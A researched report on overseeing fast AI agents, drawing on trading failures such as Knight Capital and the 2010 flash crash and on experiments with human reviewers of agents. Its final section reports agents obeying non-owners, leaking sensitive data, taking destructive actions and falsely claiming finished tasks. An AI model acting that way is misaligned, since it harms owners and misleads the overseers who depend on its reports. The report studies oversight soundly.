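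Fewer errors would get through if the ranking put most of the mistakes in the top tenth, but that requires some agreement on what counts as risky. Reviewers labelled 125 AI agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), and their agreement on risk was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. It argues that the second provides more oversight but gets worse results because the person's attention runs out.

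### Why copied agents break the averages

All these calculations use averages, which mislead when errors come in clusters. A 2% error rate might mean that one refund in fifty is wrong, hour after hour, or that the agents make no mistakes for 49 hours and then get everything wrong for one. At 80 cases an hour, both patterns average 1.6 errors an hour, but in the second all 80 errors occur within a single hour.

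Copies of one agent are likely to fail in clusters. Suppose each of the five copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together about once in ten billion nights, but if the cause is a policy file that they all read, they fail together one night in a hundred.

A shared flaw can also defeat the controls. If each copy's account has a limit of $2,000 an hour, five copies can lose $10,000 an hour, so the limit has to apply to their total. Ranking by risk may fail completely, because ranking software that uses the same faulty policy will rate every wrong refund as safe and send none to the clerks. Reviewing a few cases at random, as well as the riskiest ones, helps here. If every refund is wrong, a clerk can catch the error in the first random case she opens, provided that she checks it against something other than the faulty policy.

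Mixing models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Is governance at human speed impossible?

In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) think the problem is not only a matter of staffing. They cite reports from two security companies: CrowdStrike documented intruders using AI to move from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds, and Mandiant recorded "handoff times" of 22 seconds. A person can't notice, evaluate, escalate and act on a problem in 27 seconds. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi conclude that governing machine-speed systems this way is "an architectural impossibility" that no amount of tuning will fix.

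Their figures concern attackers, who are trying to avoid detection, and don't show how fast a company's own agents cause harm. How much 27 seconds matters also depends on what an agent can do in that time. The retailer's five faulty copies would pay about 13 wrong refunds, worth $540, while an agent with permission to delete the customer database might do so in one second.

The argument still holds against some kinds of oversight. A firm can't rely on a person to watch a fast agent and step in before any harm occurs. The argument also counts against having a person approve every action. An agent that has to wait for approval can't outrun its supervisor, but once there are more requests than she can handle, the firm must accept a growing queue, hurried approvals or far fewer actions.

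The argument does not rule out limits that people set beforehand. The head of returns can spend a week choosing an hourly limit, and the payment system can then apply it in milliseconds at three in the morning. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's own proposal relies on this. Authorised people would write the policies, thresholds and exceptions, and a software gateway would permit, change, block or escalate each action within a tenth of a second. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not built a prototype, so the tenth of a second is a target.

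The rest of the disagreement is about how much people can foresee and who has to foresee it. Writers give five main answers, which partly overlap.

### Restricting autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy and argues that developers should not build agents at the highest. The levels depend on how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The refund agent is on the fourth level, where developers decide which tools exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance.

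"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as help with a wider range of tasks, but so do many risks, and the paper finds no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Its best argument is that people can restrict only the actions they know about, whereas an agent that writes its own code can create new ones. A preset limit on the payment system is little protection if the agent can write a program that moves money some other way.

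They support this with a false alarm from 1980 in which, by their account, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human judgement but also shows that it needs time. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. A rule that kept a person in control would be much less useful between Islamabad and Delhi.

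Autonomy is also only one source of danger. The refund agent can't write code, yet its five copies lost $42,000. Banning the top level of autonomy would leave most of the retailer's problems unsolved, and the semi-autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues prefer still need somebody to review their work. Coding agents raise a different problem because their job is to write and run code. Whether the ban would cover one depends on how tightly its environment restricts it, which makes the debate about enforcement.

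### Automated enforcement

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes building the rules into the software around the agent. The software checks an action before, during and after it runs, and a router passes doubtful cases to people. A simple check, such as comparing an amount with a limit, takes a few microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a strong language model may take tens of seconds to choose its next step. Waiting for the check therefore barely slows the agent, and the response gap practically disappears for any violation that a rule describes.

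Besanson also gives an example of how to handle delays in human decisions. An agent placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more has to wait for a manager, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within ten minutes. If the retailer applied the same rule to its refunds, an overloaded team would leave some refunds unpaid, but none would be paid without a check. Customers would complain, but the money would stay in the retailer's account. Approving requests by default after ten minutes would remove human oversight when reviewers were busiest.

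In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, Besanson's system allowed no violations of its hard limits when the rules were exact. When Besanson added errors to the rules and their enforcement, violations rose roughly in proportion to the errors. The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real firm would write the right rules.

Sandberg's discussion of stock-market circuit-breakers, which halt trading after sharp price movements, explains why that is hard. A breaker needs a measurement that changes when there is trouble and only then. Otherwise it halts trading unnecessarily or misses the crisis. Circuit-breakers stop the events their designers described but may let through others, which he says can create a false sense of security. The retailer's $200 limit on each order had this flaw, because all 240 wrong payments in the earlier example were below it.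 Developers also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. These monitors may catch problems that no fixed rule describes, but they can also make mistakes.

### Extending existing governance

On another view, firms already know how to do most of this. Cosgrove argues that agents mostly inherit old problems with access. Several of the remedies that Reid and colleagues propose for overloaded reviewers would also be familiar to anyone who has run a call centre. A firm sets a maximum workload for each reviewer, tracks how old the waiting cases are and how long each check takes, and adds known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If the load goes over the maximum, the firm slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds staff.

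The legal version of this view appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a closed workshop in Washington. Sean Farrell of Microsoft said there that the law has precedents for cases in which no human is at the keyboard, and that the question is how courts will apply them. Participants also expected that if online platforms have to pay for the damage agents do, they will restrict what agents can do and insist on knowing whose they are. That would require a clear rule about who is liable, but not a new theory of oversight.

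This view is strongest where agents do familiar work at a moderate pace, and weaker where existing practice relies on people working slowly or on staff making different mistakes from one another, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. Some workshop participants doubted that liability law could adapt to every kind of harm, because it relies on ideas such as foreseeability and the reasonable person. Even if the law adapts, it does so over years and mainly after someone has suffered a loss.

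### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged their buildings and their work. If organisations absorb AI equally slowly, they have time to learn how to supervise it. Caution and regulation should slow them further where mistakes have serious consequences.

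Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry in mid-2026 partly support this. Besides the tight limits they set on customer-facing agents, the companies rarely designed agents to work together across departments, and they used internal agents mostly for work that a person could review or software could test. They gave up some of the agents' flexibility for control.

But they also describe how agents can spread despite this caution. Software suppliers are adding agents to ordinary office programs, so staff get agents they never decided to adopt. Consumers can install a powerful personal agent without asking a risk department. Some of these agents already use companies' services as customers, so a firm that is slow to adopt agents may still have to deal with other people's.

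Slow adoption also does not narrow the response gap, since the retailer could still lose $42,000 this evening. Average adoption rates are a poor guide to the firms that move first, which probably include some of the least careful.

### Shared infrastructure

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are the most doubtful that firms can cope alone. They divide deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, as on an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The further a firm moves from the first tier, the fewer of the necessary controls it can apply by itself.

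A firm may misjudge which tier it is in. If a customer sends a personal agent to argue for a refund, part of the system is outside the retailer's control, even though the retailer runs all five copies of the refund agent and so seems to be in the first tier. Suppose thousands of these personal agents discover that a certain description of a cracked kettle always gets a refund. The retailer can tighten its own policy, but it can't inspect the customers' agents, stop them or find out whether one person is behind them all. For that it would need shared arrangements, such as a common way to identify agents and the people they act for.

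Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop likewise wanted minimum standards for authentication and accountability that work across platforms. The main difficulty with this position is one they recognised themselves: they doubted that industry would agree on good practice quickly. Shared systems need rivals to cooperate and may take years to build. A firm that hasn't listed its own agents would also gain little from a global register. Connected systems of agents were rare in the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, so for now their case rests more on how they expect agents to develop than on losses that firms have already suffered.

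### What each position predicts

Most of these writers make recommendations and not forecasts, but each position implies something about what should happen as firms use more agents.

| Position | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict autonomy | Agents that write and run their own code do more serious damage than narrower agents, even with good controls | Under tight preset limits, they do no more damage than narrower agents |
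| Automate enforcement | Firms that check actions before they run have smaller losses without hiring more reviewers | Large losses continue through actions that every rule allowed |
| Extend existing governance | Firms with good access control and incident response also manage agents well | Well-run firms lose as much as careless ones |
| Rely on slow adoption | Most agents stay in narrow or supervised roles for years and gain wider powers only as firms learn to manage them | Many firms give agents wide access to live systems before they can list or stop them |
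| Build shared infrastructure | A growing share of losses involves several organisations, none of which could have prevented them alone | Most losses start and end inside one firm, whose own controls could have stopped them |

Several of these predictions could come true together, since an hourly spending limit and a shared register of agents deal with different failures. The sharpest conflict is between restricting autonomy and automating enforcement. If a firm confined a code-writing agent so well that it did no more harm than the refund agent, the case for a ban would be much weaker. But faster enforcement would not help if such agents kept finding routes that nobody had thought to block, because no rule would cover them.

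## What automated trading shows about governing fast software

Trading firms relied on fast software long before AI agents existed. The failures of that software are probably the best-documented cases of programs acting faster than the people in charge could respond. Unlike AI agents, these programs followed fixed instructions, but people faced the same problem of stopping them in time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

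Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

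The program was an order router, which split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router, so nothing would make Power Peg stop if it ever started. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change.

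In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installing the new code on eight servers missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The setting still started Power Peg on the missed server.

At 8:01 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

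After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

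In terms of the earlier loss formula, Knight spent most of the 45-minute failure deciding what to do and stopping the router, rather than detecting the problem. The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened, and senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

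### Why Knight's controls failed

Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders | They came before the router, when the orders were still correct |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | No software enforced it |
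| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown after large losses | It covered only certain strategies in one trading group |

Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit within about a second. A limit that blocked further orders could have stopped the router almost immediately, provided the account's figures were up to date.

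The checks failed because they covered only orders entering the router, and the router created the errors after that point. The kitchenware retailer would make the same mistake if it checked each refund request before the agent read it but did not limit the payments the agent issued.

### A rule already in force

Knight was breaking the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm over a preset financial limit. Brokers had to comply with parts of it from July 2011 and the rest from that November.

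Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. According to the SEC, the review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out one important trading desk until July 2012. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule requires, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

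Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to set live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

On paper, Knight had much of what people now recommend for AI agents, including a list of systems, regular reviews and a senior person responsible for the controls. None of this showed that the router could stop safely. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times larger, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure, but it seems to have misjudged the risk.

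The SEC argued that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably right, but the crucial check is easier to identify afterwards than to pick out beforehand from hundreds of possible ones.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router was broken, but software can also cause a crisis when it follows its owners' instructions. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their investigation as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces much of the report's summary.

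At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

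The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

The company had chosen the program's settings. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time, the same number took 20 minutes. Tying sales to volume kept them in proportion to the market, but this was less cautious than it might look because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

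Other safeguards contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price movements so that staff could assess the situation. Some then withdrew from the market. Others switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Unlike the futures exchange's pause, which had stopped everyone at once, these separate pauses removed buyers from a market that was still open.

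After trading closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Some of the explanations that compete with the official one involve deliberate market manipulation.

### What the rules now require

After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges and FINRA on a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. The SEC's chair described a proposed five-minute pause that would apply across all US markets. According to the official findings reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), a pause gives traders time to rethink their strategies and algorithms time to reset. The pause in futures trading during the crash lasted only five seconds, which is too short for most people to reconsider anything, so it may have worked mainly by interrupting the programs.

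The European Union has more detailed requirements under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a consolidated text, lists no known changes to the version that has applied since 3 January 2018. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British version, has the same wording.

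Identifying programs makes it easier to stop the right one. At Knight, the account that collected the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

Cancelling orders, however, does not reverse completed trades, of which Knight had 4 million, or by itself prevent a faulty program from sending new orders. European firms must therefore also have limits that apply before an order goes out. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), lists caps on order size, price and message numbers, and a throttle on repeated automatic trades. Controls that block an order are compulsory, and ESMA strongly recommends adding warnings that a trader sees before sending one.

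The non-binding guidance also covers software from outside suppliers. A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it buys and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If software set the price or quantity, the trade still counts as algorithmic and falls under the rules, even when a person intervened before the order went out.

Exchanges can also intervene. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons, or if the venue finds orders duplicated by mistake. A firm in Knight's position would no longer have to rely entirely on its own staff.

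### Evidence that the measures work

The best evidence for circuit breakers in these cases is the timing of the five-second pause. The futures price had been falling until the pause began, and it steadied when trading resumed. But this was a single event, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

Later experience in Europe is mixed. In 2022, four years after the MiFID II duties took effect, Nordic markets had a flash crash. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that the crash prompted ESMA's 2024 review of the controls that firms apply before sending orders. As at Knight, the rules already existed, but according to CMS the review found that firms' practices often differed and were "not always robust".

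The crash and the review don't show how many failures the controls prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news. ESMA wants firms to collect statistics on how often their controls are triggered. Those figures would help, but a control that blocks many harmless orders would also produce a high count.

Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA. Markets have evidently adapted to very fast software, but it is hard to say how much regulation contributed, since firms also have their own money at stake.

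### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Trading is easier to govern than most uses of AI agents, partly because exchange orders pass through a common venue, which can pause trading for everyone or cancel one member's orders. An agent may send emails, edit a database and use other companies' websites in a single task, and nobody can pause all of those at once.

Orders also have a price and a quantity, which software can instantly compare with a limit. Refunds have an amount, so the retailer can cap them similarly. It is much harder to set a numerical limit on misleading advice to a customer or a badly worded contract.

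Regulators can obtain detailed trading records. The SEC and CFTC used them, along with interviews with many firms, to reconstruct the flash crash almost second by second, but still took nearly five months to publish their findings. Someone investigating a failure involving several companies' AI agents would often first have to find out who held the logs.

The exchanges could also cancel thousands of trades on the evening of the crash. A company can sometimes reclaim a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure when an agent sends a confidential message to the wrong customer.

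In other ways, agents are easier to control. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while the refund agent takes ten seconds per case. A mistaken refund also affects few people beyond the retailer and its customer, whereas Knight's trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%.

Testing is harder, though. European firms must retest a trading algorithm after any change that could alter its behaviour. CMS reports that ESMA expects algorithms to be explainable, which many AI tools may not be. A successful test is also weaker evidence for a language model than for a fixed program, because the model's responses can vary.

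The lessons from inside Knight are the easiest to apply elsewhere because none of them depends on an exchange. The retailer can have a second person check each update, enforce payment limits after the agent's last step, send warnings to someone who reads them and authorise the on-call employee to shut the agent down. An exchange's protections are harder to copy. A payment company could cap the retailer's refunds and block its account on request, much as an exchange can cancel a member's orders, but the retailer would need a separate arrangement for the messages its agent sends.

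## What experiments show about people supervising agents

When Knight Capital's staff overlooked their router's error emails, psychologists had already spent decades studying why people supervising automated systems miss signs of trouble. Much of that work goes back to "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

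*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and may defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. The second tendency, called automation bias, varies with trust, workload and the system's reliability.

At the kitchenware retailer, Dana could get so used to approval requests that she develops the consent fatigue NIST warns about. Automation bias might lead her to accept the agent's verdict on a cracked kettle without opening the photograph. After a year of this, she might no longer be able to work through a disputed claim herself. If the agent took thirty steps to reach its verdict, she may see too few of them to judge it.

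Four recent experiments studied people who work with AI agents or review their output. Dissanayake and colleagues had people check a coding agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared displays for reviewing a web-browsing agent. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave managers identical documents with different descriptions of the author. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin measured how far an agent can steer expert analysts, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax.

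| Experiment | People and task | Errors | Comparison | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python, six short coding tasks each | Planted | Hidden fault, visible fault or no fault | Fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%) | 10.8 minutes when they noticed the fault, 5.8 when they missed it |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 technology company employees judging a web agent's answers | Natural | Standard log or redesigned display | 73% or 77% of judgements correct | 233 or 221 seconds per answer |
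| Wiles and colleagues | 813 HR and finance managers checking documents | Planted | Author described as an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee | Found about 41% of errors under the "tool" label, with no significant average difference between labels | 20 minutes for up to five documents |
| Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin | 50 analysts evaluating a farm programme with Claude Code, a coding agent | None; the agent argued for one of two reasonable methods | Agent's preference set at random | Followed the agent in 86% of decisions, against about 50% by chance | Median of 65 minutes |

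### Checks that could not find the fault

In the coding experiment, the agent's code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Each person did two tasks in which the code was correct, two in which a fault made the checks fail, and two in which the code passed despite a hidden fault.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a member's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. To find it, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

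Participants relied on the compulsory checks alone in only six of the 71 cases with a hidden fault, although the older research might lead one to expect that they would have stopped checking. They fixed 26 of the 40 faults in cases where they tested something specific to the task's requirements, and two of the other 31. Many of the failures came from people who were actively checking, but with tests that would have given the same result with or without the fault. In five cases the participant's own test exposed the fault, but the participant didn't realise what the output meant.

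In 34 of the 43 cases where a fault survived, participants still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are confident. Time was a better sign, because participants spent longer on the faults they noticed, although some of the extra minutes presumably went on repairs.

The 39% success rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the hidden faults in the billing task but 8% in the hardest task. The shortcut also appears outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code is difficult to review. They also did some of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it.

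### Habituation and feedback

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment offers a small test of this. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11.

A single success may be enough to restore trust, but the evidence is 11 cases from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, people caught hidden faults about as often before seeing a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

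No participant in the four experiments was asked to approve hundreds of requests in a row, which is what would wear Dana down. Records from live products are a better place to look for this habituation.

Feedback may help supervisors fix more faults. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks could reveal the fault and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the result still supports Reid and colleagues' suggestion of adding known errors to a review queue, provided the firm tells reviewers which ones they missed.

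### Skill and independent judgement

Bainbridge's worry about lost skill has partial support. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern suggests that supervisors need to know the work itself, and that practice in delegating it to an agent is no substitute. The results don't show that supervising erodes skill. One interviewee said her coding was getting "rusty", but researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years to measure such a decline.

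Expertise does not fully protect people from an agent's influence either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. The analysts had to make four choices of method and recommend whether to expand or end a fictional advice programme for farms. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent one of two reasonable options and told it to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data. The analysts didn't know this.

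Mediafax reports that analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments had come from.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller, with 54% backing the programme for all farms when the agent favoured that and 36% when it didn't. But the result weakens the idea of a human reviewer as an independent second opinion. The retailer could ask Dana to record her own view before she reads the agent's reasons, but she might still change her mind more often than not.

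The 50 analysts with the agent were faster than the 11 without one, who took a median of 90 minutes. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11. This is not strong evidence for using agents, because the analysts chose which group to join and those who worked alone had less experience on average.

### Judging a long chain of actions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an agent system that browses the web and shows its user a log of steps with screenshots. In their first study, 12 people used it for several tasks. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family of four, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

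Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can contain one bad step, which a summary tends to hide. The full log shows every step, but participants found it long and repetitive.

A second study with 12 people tested three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they spotted 65%, but took about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390. Participants used each kind of summary on different tasks, so the checklist may have done better because its tasks were easier.

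The researchers then built the checklist into the log, linked each item to its evidence, and tested the result on 12 new people. Half the answers they checked were wrong. Participants took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer, down from 271 with the standard log. The effect size was −0.65 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

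Accuracy barely changed, with an effect size of 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that reviewers had rejected with the standard log.

Reviewers also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (an effect size of 0.85). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks raised this confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so an item got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met the requirement. A display like this might help the retailer's clerks work through their queue faster, but on this evidence it would not help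 them catch more mistakes.

Choosing which cases people see may do more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 1,200 refund requests a day, the retailer would need about 115 fewer daily reviews with the second system, saving nearly ten hours of clerks' time. That system was probably better at signalling which of its answers needed checking. But the benefit depends on clerks catching the errors in the cases they review.

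The evidence on reviewing an agent's plan before it starts is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies in which people working with an agent did better than the agent alone, but also one in which involving people in planning did not help them judge when to trust the agent. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

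### A name and a job title

Wiles and colleagues tested whether presenting software as a colleague changes how people check its work, a part of the actor claim that earlier writers could only speculate about. They told one group of managers that the drafts came from an AI tool the managers had used. A second group heard that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. A third group heard that the author was a human employee called Alex.

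Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label made no significant difference to any main outcome. Results did differ among the roughly 23% whose companies already list AI agents on their org charts. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was 16% lower for ALEX-3 (about 0.37) than for the tool (0.44). They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager who described people at a firm with an agent called Kevin talking about errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake."

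The same managers asked for a second reviewer in about 72% of cases, compared with 50% for the tool. Wiles and colleagues rewarded managers for asking when they had missed most of the errors and penalised them for asking when they had caught most. The increase was partly sensible, because the ALEX-3 label made this subgroup's requests match the need better. A firm with a careful second reviewer might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but not if that reviewer also assumes that someone else is checking.

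There are several reasons to be cautious about the subgroup result. Only about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each label, if it made up 23% of those who finished the experiment. The researchers assigned labels at random but not employers, so another feature of these companies could explain the result. Company size, industry and use of AI, however, did not produce the same pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the name, because the tool had arrived recently while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check an established colleague less. The researchers marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary.

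Krass writes that managers were most careful when they believed a person had done the work. But in the March draft, the human label did not significantly improve accuracy over the tool label. Managers seem to have treated ALEX-3 as neither a tool nor a member of staff.

The experiment didn't test separate accounts, spending caps or logs, so its findings don't count against the security version of the actor claim. The retailer can give its refund agent all three without presenting it as an employee. The findings are a bigger problem for the management version, because it encourages firms to describe the agent's work as a job. Wiles and colleagues advise firms that do so to name a person accountable for each agent and to set minimum standards for review.

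### Agents that obey the wrong person

In these experiments, only the supervisor dealt with the agent. Real agents may also receive messages from customers, strangers and other agents. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in both ordinary and hostile ways. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers reported eleven cases in detail.

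Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. They were also vulnerable to impersonation, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. At the retailer, a customer who claimed to be Dana might get the refund agent to do something that only Dana may authorise. The agent's separate account would record the action accurately but wouldn't show who gave the instruction. A delegation token that names Dana would help, as long as the payment system checks the token instead of relying on what the agent reports.

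In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when a participant ordered food through Magentic-UI. The log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. Supervisors therefore need evidence from the system the agent has changed, as well as the agent's account.

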